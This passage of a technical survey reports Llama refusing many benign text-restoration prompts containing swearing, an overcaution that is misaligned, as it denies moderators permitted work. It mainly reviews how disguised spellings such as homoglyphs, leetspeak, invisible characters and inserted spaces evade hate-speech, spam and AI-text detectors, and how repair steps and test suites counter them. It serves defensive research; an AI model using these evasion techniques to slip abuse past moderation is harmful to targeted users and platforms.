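Researchers can search only for disguises they can describe. Cooper and colleagues looked only for Cyrillic versions of words on a list, so their dataset leaves out disguises that use other alphabets and insults that weren't on the list. Many labelled datasets, including Davidson and colleagues', start from a keyword search, which misses a tweet if its only listed word is misspelt.

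ANTHRO searches more broadly, but Le and colleagues deliberately chose datasets likely to contain altered words, and over two-thirds of the texts were hateful news comments. The program also misses some disguises. In the attacks, it accepted only variants one edit away from the original, which excludes "dirrrty", and a search by sound won't find an emoji that stands for a word because of what it shows.

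Other collections are selective in different ways. Guo and colleagues picked their RedNote comments by hand to fit categories of sound-alikes, while *EvoHarmBench* contains only posts that escaped moderation and were later reported by users.

Testing on a second collection doesn't necessarily solve this. Le and colleagues trained BERT on real variants from a separate set of news comments, which cut ANTHRO's success rate from 75% to 35%, so the two collections evidently have much in common. But the same search method found the variants in both, so the result doesn't cover disguises that the method can't find.

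A better count would start with a random sample of posts from before moderation, read in full by people who know the community. Zhang and colleagues did part of this. Two of them, both otome players for over six years, labelled 4,308 randomly chosen posts by hand, but the team counted disguises from the model's spans. Even expert readers can miss a code they have never seen, and only the platforms can supply the posts their filters blocked.

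## Defences and their false alarms

The two main defences against disguises like "1d10t" are restoring the word to "idiot" before the text reaches the detector and training the detector on disguised text. Restoring needs no retraining and works with any detector, even one that another company runs. But a rule that turns digits into letters will also change room numbers, and one that turns Cyrillic letters into Latin ones will also change Russian text.

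### The steps of a repair pipeline

Normalisation is usually a series of small steps, each undoing one kind of edit. In a post such as "Room 101: ｉ d і i 0 t", the first "i" is a full-width letter from East Asian typography, the second is Cyrillic, and an invisible character follows the "d".

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Set links and numbers aside | Room ▢: ｉ d і i 0 t |
| Apply a Unicode normal form (NFKC) | Room ▢: i d і i 0 t |
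| Change look-alikes to Latin letters | Room ▢: i d i i 0 t |
| Remove invisible characters | Looks the same, but is one code point shorter |
| Join letters that stand alone | Room ▢: idii0t |
| Collapse repeated letters | Room ▢: idi0t |
| Reverse leetspeak and put the number back | Room 101: idiot |

Without the first step, the last one would produce "Room ioi". The first step must also leave the lone 0 unprotected, so it can protect only numbers of two or more digits. Collapsing must come after the look-alike step, because a program treats a Cyrillic "і" and a Latin "i" as different characters, not as a repeat. It must also come after joining, because spaces separate the two letters.

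No single order of steps works for every disguise. The order above turns "id1iot" into "idiiot", because the double "i" appears only after the 1 is replaced, when repeated letters have already been collapsed. Repeating the whole pipeline until the text stops changing fixes this.

### Why normal forms leave Cyrillic alone

Unicode defines four normal forms. NFC and NFD merge different encodings of one character, such as the two ways of storing "ü". NFKC and NFKD also merge stylistic variants, so full-width letters become ordinary ones and the joined "ﬁ" becomes "f" and "i". The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) warns against applying NFKC and NFKD blindly, because they can remove styling that carries meaning, as when 2⁵ becomes 25.

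None of the four Unicode normalization forms turns Cyrillic "а" into Latin "a", because merging letters from different alphabets would corrupt Russian text. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, homoglyphs got 41% of AI-written texts past a detector, and NFKC did not reduce that share.

Look-alikes need a separate table. The Unicode Consortium publishes one with its security standard, along with a method that reduces a text to a "skeleton". The method puts the characters in the order they appear on screen, splits accented letters into letter and accent, and drops characters that are normally invisible. It then replaces each remaining character with the prototype shared by all its look-alikes, and splits off accents again. Two strings are confusable if their skeletons match. The prototype of Cyrillic "а" is Latin "a", so "pаypаl" with two Cyrillic letters has the same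 skeleton as "paypal".

Skeletons are meant for comparing strings and make poor input for a detector. The prototype of "m" is "rn", so the skeleton of "moron" is "rnoron". A word list can still match it by storing the skeletons of its entries, but a neural detector would receive an unfamiliar word. Capital "I" and the digit 1 both become "l", while small "i" stays the same, so neither "IDIOT" nor "1d10t" has the same skeleton as "idiot". Their skeletons match each other if the software ignores case, so a list that also stores the skeleton of each word in capitals would catch "1d10t".

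The table and the normal forms sometimes disagree, so it matters which is applied first. *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, by the developer paultendo, gives the example of "teſt", spelt with the long "s" of old printing. NFKC turns it into "test", because the character is a kind of "s", while the table turns it into "teft", because the character looks like an "f". Running NFKC first avoids all 31 conflicts. It also makes much of the table redundant. Of about 6,565 entries, paultendo kept 613 that still matter for spotting imitations of Latin letters and digits.

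### A bigger table can be worse

The full Unicode table covers more disguises than a smaller, hand-picked table, but it can also cause more false alarms. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) compared the two on detectors of AI-written text. The full table reversed 98% of the substituted characters, compared with 62% for the smaller one, but it failed to restore detection. It also raised the rate of false accusations against human writers for four of nine detectors, while the smaller table raised it for none. On one collection, the full table rewrote 15% of documents that nobody had disguised, compared with 3% for the smaller one.

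These detectors look for machine-like style, so they may be more sensitive to stray changes than insult detectors are. Still, the share of disguises a table reverses is a poor measure of how much it helps. Anyone choosing a table should also run it over ordinary posts and count how many it changes.

Small tables of look-alike characters go out of date. Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu (2025), in *The Lies Characters Tell*, found look-alikes new to their collection of offensive tweets in every year from 2009 to 2022. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode 18.0.0* also adds 13,047 characters, although many belong to historical scripts that would be little use for imitating English.

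### Baszta's repair step

Górski and colleagues added a repair step to Baszta, their Polish classifier, without retraining it. The step protects links, email addresses and numbers, then replaces Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes, repairs spacing, collapses repeated characters and decodes leetspeak. They tested six edits on 520 prompts. On the unedited prompts, macro F1 was 0.496.

| Edit | Macro F1, no repair | Macro F1, repaired | Flip rate, no repair | Flip rate, repaired |
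|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homoglyphs | 0.477 | 0.496 | 5.5% | 0% |
| Leetspeak | 0.415 | 0.471 | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Spaces inserted | 0.409 | 0.485 | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Letters repeated | 0.296 | 0.476 | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Polish accents removed | 0.486 | 0.486 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Several edits combined | 0.343 | 0.426 | 12.4% | 7.8% |

Repair helped most with repeated letters, the edit that had done the most damage. Leetspeak was harder to undo than homoglyphs, perhaps because a 1 can stand for "i" or "l". Górski and colleagues chose not to restore missing accents, since the plain letters don't show where the accents were, so those scores are the same with and without repair. When several kinds of edit were combined, repair recovered only about half of the loss. A determined abuser has no reason to use only one kind of edit, so this row may be the most realistic.

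Górski and colleagues point out that they were reversing edits they had made themselves, and that Baszta had been trained on three of the six. The results therefore show that the step works on known edits, but give little evidence of how well it would work against an abuser who adapts to it.

The test also can't show false alarms, because all 520 prompts are harmful. It reveals little about insults, since 97% of the prompts concern crime and only a handful are vulgar. False alarms were already a problem for Baszta. Without the repair step, it flagged 36% of the harmless texts in PolyGuard-PL, a separate Polish benchmark. Any change that makes more text look offensive should be tested on harmless texts like these.

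### Asking a language model to restore the text

Cooper and colleagues replaced the fixed table with an LLM. In their direct method, the model decides which characters to change back to Latin letters. In the indirect method, a program first replaces every non-Latin character with an underscore, and the model fills the gaps from context. They tried both methods on the 700 labelled tweets from their earlier homoglyph study and ran four hate speech detectors on the restored tweets. The table shows the detectors' F1 scores.

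| Text | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 | Detector 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As posted | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, filling gaps | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o mini, filling gaps | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o mini, direct | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Restored by hand | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

GPT-4o mini's direct repairs were almost as useful as human ones. Filling gaps worked less well, and with Llama, three of the four detectors performed worse than with no repair. One reason is that 172 of the 2,433 disguised spellings that Cooper and colleagues had collected consisted entirely of look-alike characters, so replacing these with underscores left no letters to guess from.

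None of the four standard tools gave any detector an F1 above 0.52, which is no better than the best score on the unrepaired tweets. Two of the tools were Unicode normal forms, which don't convert Cyrillic letters to Latin ones. Another, Unidecode, converts them by sound. Cyrillic "р" is pronounced like "r", so "stupid" with that letter in place of the "p" becomes "sturid". The tools' effect on each detector is hard to judge because the rows of results are probably in the wrong order. Three of the four scores for NFC, one of the normal forms, exactly match the unrepaired scores of other detectors.

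The study also helps explain why training on disguised tweets raised scores sharply in the earlier one. Cooper and colleagues also trained the same four detectors on the hand-restored tweets, and F1 rose from 0.57–0.71 to 0.91–0.94. These tweets contained no look-alikes, so much of the original gain must have come from learning what this sample's hate speech looks like. Look-alikes still did some harm after training, since detectors trained and tested on the disguised tweets scored only 0.70–0.88.

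LLM repair can also fail. Both models sometimes censored swear words while restoring them, which hides evidence the detector needs. In one tweet, Llama replaced most of a swear word with asterisks, although only one letter had been disguised. GPT-4o mini never refused to restore a tweet, but Llama refused more than 10% of the tuning tweets in 20 of the 80 prompt set-ups, and 95% in the worst one. Llama's refusals were most common when the examples in the prompt contained swearing.

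Nearly all of these tweets are offensive, so results on them don't show what an LLM would do to harmless posts in two languages. The indirect method looks especially risky for such posts, because it would blank out every Cyrillic letter of a Russian quotation and ask for English in its place. A site that can afford an LLM call for every post could instead ask the model whether the post is abusive.

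### When training on edits carries over

Training on edited examples can teach a detector to handle damaged words in general, or only to recognise the kinds of damage it was trained on, as with Gröndahl and colleagues' leetspeak. A test can distinguish the two only if it includes kinds of edit that were left out of training.

*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) did this with a BERT model that detects spam text messages. One version was trained on every kind of edit in the study, and another on only two, inserted letters and invisible characters. The table shows the share of edited spam that each version caught.

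| Edit in the test | No edited training | Two other edits in training | All edits in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space inserted | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Text-direction controls | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% |
| Homoglyphs | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |

Training on the two edits achieved two-thirds of the possible gain for homoglyphs and half for inserted spaces, so by this measure it carried over better to homoglyphs. The paper concludes that training carries over almost perfectly to similar edits and less well to homoglyphs, where a gap of 19.8 points remains. But BERT already caught 94% of spam with inserted spaces before this training, so there was little left to gain.

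BERT may instead have learned that strange characters mean spam, since all the added training examples were spam. This would help its test score, because the test contains no edited versions of legitimate messages. False alarms on ordinary messages did rise, from 0.30% to 0.82% after training on all the edits, or from about 15 to 41 in a test set of 5,000. The paper calls the increase marginal, but it could matter to a phone company that delivers millions of legitimate messages a day.

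Training carried over much less with toxic comments. *ContiGuard* (Kang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trained BERT on one of nine edits at a time and tested it on the others. Accuracy fell for almost every new edit, often to the level of guessing. Spam may be easier because a message offering a prize contains plenty of other clues, and the spam study left links and phone numbers intact. A single word may be all that makes a comment toxic. The training also differed, since the spam detector was trained on all the ordinary messages as well, while the toxicity detectors were trained on only one kind of edited text.

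ContiGuard learns new edits one after another and keeps training on some old examples so that it doesn't forget them. An LLM also supplies a possible meaning for each disguised text. ContiGuard averaged 86.5% accuracy after all nine edits, but BERT trained on all nine at once reached 85.9%. So most of the benefit comes from having seen the edits, and ContiGuard's main advantage is that the operator doesn't have to retrain on everything whenever a new one appears.

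Even a specialised method can do well against one attack and poorly against another. *Semantic Aggregated Adversarial Training Framework for Hate Speech Detection* (Zhang et al.) reports that one character-level attack on OLID had a success rate of 27% against its detector, compared with 53% to 71% against seven others. Under TextBugger, which also alters characters, its detector's rate was 59%, and four of the seven others had lower rates. These rates can't be the share of initially correct decisions that the attack reversed, because that would imply an accuracy above 100% before the attack. The detectors can still be compared if the same formula was used for all of them.

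Training on altered text can also make a detector less accurate on ordinary text. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025), adding one altered example for every three clean ones lowered accuracy on unaltered Jigsaw comments by 6.1 points for BERT and 10.9 for RoBERTa. Most Jigsaw comments are harmless, so a loss this large probably includes many new false alarms. The Chinese models trained on sound-alikes did no worse on plain text, so the loss is avoidable, but builders have to check for it.

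Developers who combine training with repair must decide whether to clean the training data too. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a detector of AI-written text, originally cleaned both its training data and the texts it had to classify. Cleaning the training data turned out to remove the disguised examples the model was supposed to learn from, so the detector now trains on raw text and cleans only the texts it classifies.

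### Perspective's character-level model

Another approach is to build a detector without a fixed vocabulary, so misspellings can't fall outside it. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Tran and colleagues, 2022) describes such a model. It takes in bytes and learns during training how to group them, so one model can serve many languages. It beat the comparison models on several tests, including one with disguised but readable text.

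Perspective still lost accuracy on disguised text in tests by Kang, Miao and colleagues, falling from about 87% on plain comments to an average of 65% across the nine edits. It did best when symbols were inserted into words (77%) and was close to guessing when abbreviations replaced phrases (51%). Its accuracy was 61% with letters removed and 65% with leetspeak. It is unclear which model the service was running at the time, so these results describe Perspective as its users found it and can't be attributed to the 2022 design.

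### What repair does to honest text

Most of the text that passes through a repair step was never disguised, and every step can damage some of it.

**Other languages and scripts.** Russian "сор" ("litter") becomes "cop" when a program replaces its letters with Latin look-alikes. A sensible precaution is to change letters only in words that mix alphabets. This would spare "сор", but it would miss disguises written entirely in Cyrillic, which made up 7% of the spellings that Cooper and colleagues collected. Removing accents is just as risky. Spanish "año" ("year") becomes "ano" ("anus"), and the Vietnamese name Phúc becomes "Phuc", which a detector could take for a misspelt English swear word. Removing every invisible character breaks Persian spelling and splits emoji made of several joined together.

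Cyrillic alone is a weak sign of hate or harassment in the *World of Tanks* game chat that Guragain, Estecha Garitagoitia and colleagues (2026) studied in *thaulab@EEUCA 2026*. It appears in 22.6% of the messages labelled as hate or harassment, compared with 6.9% of all messages. But only 0.65% of messages are hate or harassment, so only about 2% of the messages with Cyrillic fall into that category. Many of the rest are presumably ordinary chat in Russian or Ukrainian.

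Deleting spaces to undo a disguise turns "red umbrella" into "redumbrella", which contains "dumb". A word list that looks for entries inside longer words would flag it, just as it would find "hell" in "shell". Joining only letters that stand alone leaves "red umbrella" unchanged but misses "idi ot". Collapsing every double letter turns "good" into "god" and, worse, hides an offensive word by turning "ass" into "as". Collapsing only runs of three or more identical letters leaves "idiiot" unchanged.

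A spell checker changes words that aren't in its dictionary, including many surnames and dialect spellings. It may turn "dat", a common dialect spelling of "that", into "date" or "data". Usually this only makes the sentence odd, but it becomes unfair if the site counts these changes as evidence of evasion, because people who write in dialect would then look suspicious in every post.

Some disguised words can be repaired in more than one way. "Idot" is one letter away from both "idiot" and "dot", and "cr*p" could be "crap" or "crop". A program that always picks the ruder word will flag some harmless text, while one that always picks the more common word will miss some insults. Human readers can usually tell from context which word was meant. An LLM can use context too, but a substitution table can't.

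### Repair the text or score both versions

A site can score only the repaired text, or score both the original and the repaired text and use the higher score. Direct comparisons of the two methods on offensive language are hard to find, but their differences are simple to work out.

Taking the higher of the original and repaired texts' scores protects against bad repairs. If collapsing repeated letters turns "You are an ass" into "You are an as", or an LLM censors a swear word while restoring it, the original still gets a high score. At a given threshold, this method catches everything the detector would catch by scoring either version alone.

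Scoring both the original and the repaired text also keeps every false alarm from both versions. Repair can add false alarms only on texts it changes, because an unchanged text gets the same score twice. Out of 10,000 harmless comments, a table that rewrites 3% can add at most 300 false alarms, while one that rewrites 15% can add up to 1,500. The site can skip the second scoring for unchanged texts, so the method needs little extra computation.

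Taking the higher of a text's scores before and after cleaning has a drawback when the disguise itself sets off the detector. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, invisible characters made one detector of AI-written text wrongly flag 98.5% of human writers. Cleaning the text reduced this to 1.0%, but taking the higher score would have kept nearly all of the false alarms. A detector trained on disguised abuse but not on disguised harmless text could behave similarly.

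Removing an invisible character from the middle of an English word, or changing a single Cyrillic letter in it back to Latin, is almost certainly correct, so the site can discard the original text. Reversing leetspeak, collapsing repeated characters and correcting spelling are guesses, so the site should keep the original, score both versions and use the higher score. Because this can raise a post's score but never lower it, the site should also recalibrate its threshold on ordinary harmless posts.

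Guragain and colleagues limit the damage in another way, by running two detectors and applying language rules only to the roughly 6% of messages that the detectors classify differently. With the rules, precision rose from 0.571 to 0.633 and recall barely changed. This keeps the rules away from most harmless messages, but it can't catch a disguised message that both detectors classify as harmless.

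## Existing test suites

Functional testing, a method borrowed from software engineering, can help operators find out which disguises still get through after they add a repair step or retrain a detector. The tester writes many small sets of cases, each checking one ability, such as recognising a threat or reading leetspeak, and scores each set separately. The method needs only the detector's output, so it also works on commercial services.

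### Why an average isn't enough

HateCheck has 3,728 test sentences, including 173 hateful ones in leetspeak. A detector that missed all 173 and made no other mistakes would have an accuracy of 95.4% and a balanced accuracy of 0.966. The best of the four models that Wang and Song tested in September 2026 also had a balanced accuracy of 0.966. Its mistakes were certainly not all in leetspeak, but nobody could tell that from the average.

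A detector's scores can differ widely between individual tests. In December 2020, Perspective classified 76.6% of HateCheck's sentences correctly. It recognised every direct threat, but wrongly flagged 96% of the sentences that negate a hateful statement, such as one saying that no member of a group deserves to die. It also flagged more than 80% of the sentences that quote or mention hate in order to condemn it. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial services, found that such services still flag counter-speech of this kind too often.

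### Building HateCheck

For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) drew on earlier research and on interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. Few had a technical background, but most had been targets of online hate. The researchers listed 59 abilities to test and kept 29. They dropped those where people disagree about the right answer, such as judging hateful jokes.

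Eighteen of the tests contain hateful sentences, and the other eleven contain harmless ones that resemble them. "I love immigrants", for example, is the counterpart of a hateful sentence with the opposite meaning. The researchers made most of the sentences from templates, filling a blank with the name of each group: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Only the name changes in these sentences, so the wording around it can't explain why a detector does worse on one group.

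Ten trained annotators then checked the 3,901 sentences in the first version, and five of them judged each sentence. At least four of the five agreed with the intended label on all but 22 sentences. The researchers removed those 22 and every other sentence made from the same templates, which left 3,728.

This makes the labels unusually reliable, but it also makes the sentences simpler than real posts. The test sentences average nine words, and each usually contains one kind of hate. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good score shows only the absence of a particular weakness. GPT-6 Sol's results support this warning, since it did far better on HateCheck than on real comments.

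### The five spelling tests

Five of the 29 tests contain hateful sentences with altered spelling, 760 in all. Röttger and colleagues ran the suite on two versions of BERT and on two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja. One version of BERT was trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweets and the other on a larger Twitter collection. The table shows the share of hateful sentences each detector caught. For comparison, the first row gives the results for plainly stated hate in normal spelling.

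| Test (edit shown on "idiot") | Sentences | BERT, Davidson tweets | BERT, larger collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly stated hate | 140 | 88.6% | 90.7% | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| Adjacent letters swapped (idoit) | 133 | 69.9% | 58.6% | 88.7% | 11.3% |
| Letter missing (idot) | 140 | 59.3% | 47.9% | 74.3% | 0.0% |
| Space between words missing (anidiot) | 141 | 68.1% | 51.1% | 80.1% | 13.5% |
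| Spaces between letters (i d i o t) | 173 | 43.9% | 37.6% | 74.0% | 22.5% |
| Leetspeak (1d10t) | 173 | 48.0% | 43.9% | 68.2% | 16.2% |

These results date from December 2020 and January 2021, so they are not a guide to current detectors. The first row also makes respelling look more damaging than it was, because the respelt sentences express several kinds of hate, some of which are harder to detect in any spelling. For example, Perspective caught only 66.0% of normally spelt sentences with slurs.

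Pooling the tests gives a fairer comparison. Perspective caught about 95% of the hateful sentences in normal spelling and 76% of the respelt ones. The BERT trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweets caught 83% and 57%, and the other BERT 73% and 47%. Respelling therefore lowered the three detectors' catch rates by roughly 19 to 27 percentage points, though the two pools don't contain exactly the same mix of sentences.

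### Newer models on the same sentences

In *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection*, Das, Pandey and Mukherjee (2023) gave GPT-3.5-turbo, a general-purpose chatbot model, a definition of hate speech and asked for a yes or no. It caught every sentence in four of the five spelling tests and 99.3% in the fifth, where the spaces between words were missing.

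A different definition of hate speech might have changed the scores. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) tested three small open models with various definitions on HateCheck and two other datasets. More detailed definitions reduced missed hate in some cases and mainly reduced false alarms in others, and the effect varied by model.

Newer classifiers can still struggle with respelling. In 2026, Baszta was weak on spaced letters in the Polish version of HateCheck. Spaced letters had also been the hardest spelling test for both BERT models.

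The four LLMs in Wang and Song's test made few mistakes. All four misclassified the same 26 sentences, but 24 of these were insults to individuals or to unprotected groups, which HateCheck labels as harmless. At most two of the 26 could therefore have been respelt sentences.

When one of these models misses a respelt sentence, the spelling may not be the cause. Wang and Song compared sentences with close variants that have the same label, including respelt versions. Hy4 Preview's correctness on the two sentences in a pair had a correlation of 0.55, where 0 is no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The model often missed a hateful statement about women in both spellings. Anyone who looked only at the results for respelt sentences would have attributed those misses to the disguise.

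### No harmless misspellings

All 760 respelt sentences are hateful, so a detector that flagged every text with odd spelling, including harmless ones such as "I lvoe my new nieghbours", would score 100% on all five tests.

Other parts of HateCheck guard against this kind of shortcut. A detector that flags every swear word does well on hateful swearing but fails the test of harmless swearing. The spelling tests include no matching harmless sentences, so some results are ambiguous. SiftNinja caught about 7% of hateful sentences in normal spelling and 13% of the respelt ones. This may be because more of the respelt sentences contained slurs, the only kind of hate it often caught, or because it flagged odd spelling itself. Benign controls, harmless sentences with the same edits, would help to distinguish these explanations.

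Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues included harmless counterparts in their emoji suite, which exposed false positives that HateCheck would have missed. On the suite's test that replaces letters with emoji, Das and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo caught all the hateful sentences. But it passed only 71.8% of the harmless sentences that express dislike of something unprotected, such as dogs, and 51.6% of those that criticise people for using a slur.

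The 51.6% is weak evidence that the disguise caused errors, because GPT-3.5-turbo did about as badly on counter-speech in normal spelling, passing 41.0% and 59.6% of the cases in HateCheck's two tests of it. The 71.8% is stronger evidence, because the model correctly classified every normally spelt HateCheck sentence that attacks an object. The emoji letters therefore probably caused some of these false alarms.

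### Adapting the tests to Arabic and Mandarin

A translated suite needs its own spelling tests, because tests such as swapping adjacent letters make little sense in a script without letters. *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) contains suites for ten languages, with 36,582 sentences in total. For each language, a native speaker with experience of hate speech research or labelling wrote the sentences, starting from the English ones.

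The Arabic suite keeps the English test with added spaces and replaces the other four. Two of the new tests cover repeated characters and Arabizi, the chat spelling that uses Latin letters and digits. The Mandarin suite replaces all five English tests with three. One replaces a character with a homophone, such as 沙 (*shā*, "sand") for 杀 (*shā*, "kill"). Another splits a character into its parts, turning 狗 ("dog") into 犭句, and the last spells a character in pinyin.

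Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues tested a multilingual transformer they had trained on hate speech in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. Das and colleagues later ran GPT-3.5-turbo on the same sentences. The table shows the share each model caught.

| Language | Edit | Multilingual transformer | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Spaces between letters | 65.8% | 85.6% |
| Arabic | Latin character replacement | 83.0% | 85.7% |
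| Arabic | Repeated characters | 82.9% | 92.5% |
| Arabic | Arabizi | 60.9% | 75.9% |
| Arabic | Accepted alternative spellings | 85.6% | 95.9% |
| Mandarin | Homophones | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Mandarin | Characters split into parts | 87.7% | 93.8% |
| Mandarin | Pinyin | 76.5% | 94.6% |

The Arabizi score understates how well GPT-3.5-turbo read Arabizi. The model gave no usable answer for 20.3% of these sentences and labelled only about 4% harmless. A site could send the unanswered sentences to a human moderator.

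The transformer's Arabic scores probably overstate how well it works, because it flagged most Arabic text, including more than half of the neutral sentences that merely mention a group.

In Mandarin, the transformer caught 89.3% of the sentences with homophones, compared with 76.4% of the plainly stated hate in normal spelling. The homophone test seems easy, because replacing "kill" with "sand" produces a sentence that makes no sense as written, and the rest of it may still sound threatening. Many of the RedNote comments that Guo and colleagues collected read naturally in both senses, and models did far worse on those.

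The labels are also less certain than in English. At least two of three annotators disagreed with the intended label for 11.5% of the Mandarin sentences and 7.1% of the Arabic ones. Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues attributed most of the disagreement to annotators not following the guidelines, so they kept every sentence and published the individual judgements.

*SEAHateCheck* (2026), which extends the method to Southeast Asia, leaves out spelling tests for most of its languages to simplify translation but keeps them for Indonesian, Tagalog and Vietnamese.

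### Testing pairs of decisions

HateCheck and ToxiCloakCN are fixed lists of sentences, but metamorphic testing can produce new cases from any text. The tester chooses an edit that should not affect the decision, applies it to a seed text and compares the detector's decisions on the two versions. If *f* is the detector, *x* the seed text and *T* the edit, the expected relation is *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*). For example, a detector that flags "You are an idiot" should also flag "You are an id.iot". If it doesn't, the tester has found an error without anyone labeling the second sentence.

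The method depends on edits that preserve the meaning. For *MTTM*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) looked for such edits in 2,000 English and Chinese messages from existing datasets. Annotators judged 1,476 of them toxic and thought the writers of 121 had altered the wording to avoid moderation. The researchers derived eleven relations from these 121. Sound-alikes were the most common edit, at 36.4%, followed by abbreviations (15.7%), switching to another language (14.9%) and inserted characters (13.2%). The least common, merging two letters into one that looks similar, appeared in only one message.

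Wang and colleagues then applied the edits to abusive texts, changing words from a list of 20 typical of each dataset. They tested Perspective and a BERT model called HateXplain on English texts, and the moderation services of Baidu and Huawei on Chinese texts. The table shows the share of edited texts that each detector missed, counting only texts it had caught before the edit.

| Edit | Perspective | HateXplain | Baidu | Huawei |
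|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | 19.4% | 91.2% | 28.0% | 75.9% |
| Characters split into parts | 30.9% | 53.1% | 16.3% | 52.7% |
| Symbols inserted | 57.1% | 88.9% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| Ordinary characters inserted or repeated | 72.7% | 88.9% | 12.1% | 56.2% |
| Characters masked | 50.8% | 88.9% | 19.8% | 50.3% |
| Characters swapped | 64.3% | 66.2% | 10.2% | 54.8% |
| Words translated | 57.7% | 84.1% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
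| Sound-alikes | 73.4% | 85.6% | 26.8% | 77.4% |
| Abbreviations | 83.9% | 88.9% | 22.7% | 63.4% |
| Space inserted in a word | 68.2% | 85.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Harmless sentence added | 41.7% | 4.6% | 24.7% | 0.0% |
| Two edits combined | 75.1% | 90.3% | 30.5% | 79.8% |

The eleventh relation, merging letters, is missing because it exposed no errors in any system.

Inserted spaces and symbols had almost no effect on Baidu's and Huawei's detectors, probably because both companies remove them first. Wang and colleagues cite a Baidu patent that describes this step. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so deleting them is much safer than in English. The table therefore can't show which company has the better detector.

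Counting only the texts a detector caught before any edit also leaves out the ones it missed. Huawei caught 39% of the unedited abusive texts, Baidu 65% and Perspective 80%. With sound-alikes, Huawei would catch about 9% of all the abusive texts, Baidu 48% and Perspective 21%.

The abstract of *MTTM* gives maximum error rates of 83.9% for Google, 51% for Baidu and 82.5% for Huawei. Google's figure is for abuse, but the other two are for spam, and Baidu's highest rate in the results is 52.2%, not 51%. On abuse, the maximums for Baidu and Huawei were 38.0% and 79.8%.

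Some of the edits may have removed the abuse. The abbreviation rule keeps only first letters, which works for a stock phrase but turns a single word such as "idiot" into "i". Two annotators rated 1,100 edited sentences, 100 for each of the eleven kinds of edit, and gave them an average of 4.51 out of 5 for toxicity and 4.12 for realism. These averages are high, but they could hide one kind of edit that often destroyed the meaning. Perspective's 83.9%, the highest rate for any commercial service on abuse, is for abbreviations, so it is the most doubtful.

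### Training on the tests

Test texts that fool a detector can also be used to retrain it. Wang and colleagues trained a BERT model on Davidson and colleagues' tweet dataset, collected 300 edited texts that fooled it, and retrained it with those texts added. Its error rate fell from 71.3% to 0% on look-alikes, from 62.5% to 3.1% on sound-alikes, and from 81.4% to 3.5% on combined edits. Accuracy on unedited tweets fell slightly, from 91.5% to 91.2%.

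The model may have memorised the new forms of the altered words, as with Gröndahl and colleagues' leetspeak, rather than learned to read disguised words in general, because the same program altered the same 20 words for training and testing. It could also have learned that odd spelling means abuse, since all 300 added texts were toxic. The test could not reveal this because it had no edited harmless texts.

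In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) withheld parts of the HateCheck test suite from training to examine what a model learns from the rest. They trained BERT on ordinary tweets and then on about half of HateCheck's sentences. In separate experiments, they withheld one of the 29 tests, one of the seven target groups, or a whole class of related tests, such as all five spelling tests.

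The extra training greatly improved accuracy on the tests it covered. It also helped with withheld tests and groups, but not with withheld classes. A model can therefore improve on leetspeak by training on the other spelling tests, but training on threats and slurs probably won't teach it to read misspellings. Improvement on a withheld spelling test wouldn't necessarily show that the model can read misspellings either, because all five spelling tests have the same correct answer and a model that learned to flag odd spelling would also improve. The published results are averages over all the tests and don't report the spelling tests separately.

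Macro F1 on ordinary tweets fell after the extra training, so a model trained on HateCheck can score much higher on it while getting worse at the real task. Recent scores may be inflated in the same way. Melis and colleagues tested three small models and could be sure that only one of them, Flan-T5, had not seen HateCheck.

Two of the tweets show what the model learned from the extra training. For one that contained a misspelt slur, the probability the model gave to the correct label, hateful, rose from 5% to almost 100%. The other was a request for a scholarship, written with spaces between the letters, and the probability the model gave to it being harmless fell from 98% to 1%. Luz de Araujo and Roth chose these tweets because the predictions changed so much, so the examples don't show how often such errors occur. The researchers link the second error to the lack of harmless sentences in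 the spelling tests, and suggest training on tests that check whether a decision stays the same after a text is edited. That would help only if the training also included edited harmless texts, which the 300 texts added by Wang and colleagues did not.

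## Designing and scoring an evasion test suite

HateCheck and MTTM are good models for an evasion test, but an operator who depends on a detector needs a private suite too. Every site has its own policy, languages and cleaning steps, and the public test sentences may already be in the detector's training data.

### Choosing seed texts

A seed text is an unedited, labelled text from which the tester makes disguised versions. The tester divides the site's policy into categories, such as insults, threats and hate speech, and collects seeds for each category in each language the site moderates. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, call such a combination of category and language a slice. Their slices also fix the market, the part of the product, the model version and the time window, because comparing numbers from different slices can produce false findings.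 If a detector catches 90% of English insults and 70% of Polish threats, the tester can't tell whether the language or the category caused the difference.

The suite should include seeds that the current detector misses even in plain spelling. These can't show whether a disguise works on that detector, but the next version may catch them. Dropping them would tailor the suite to what the current detector already catches.

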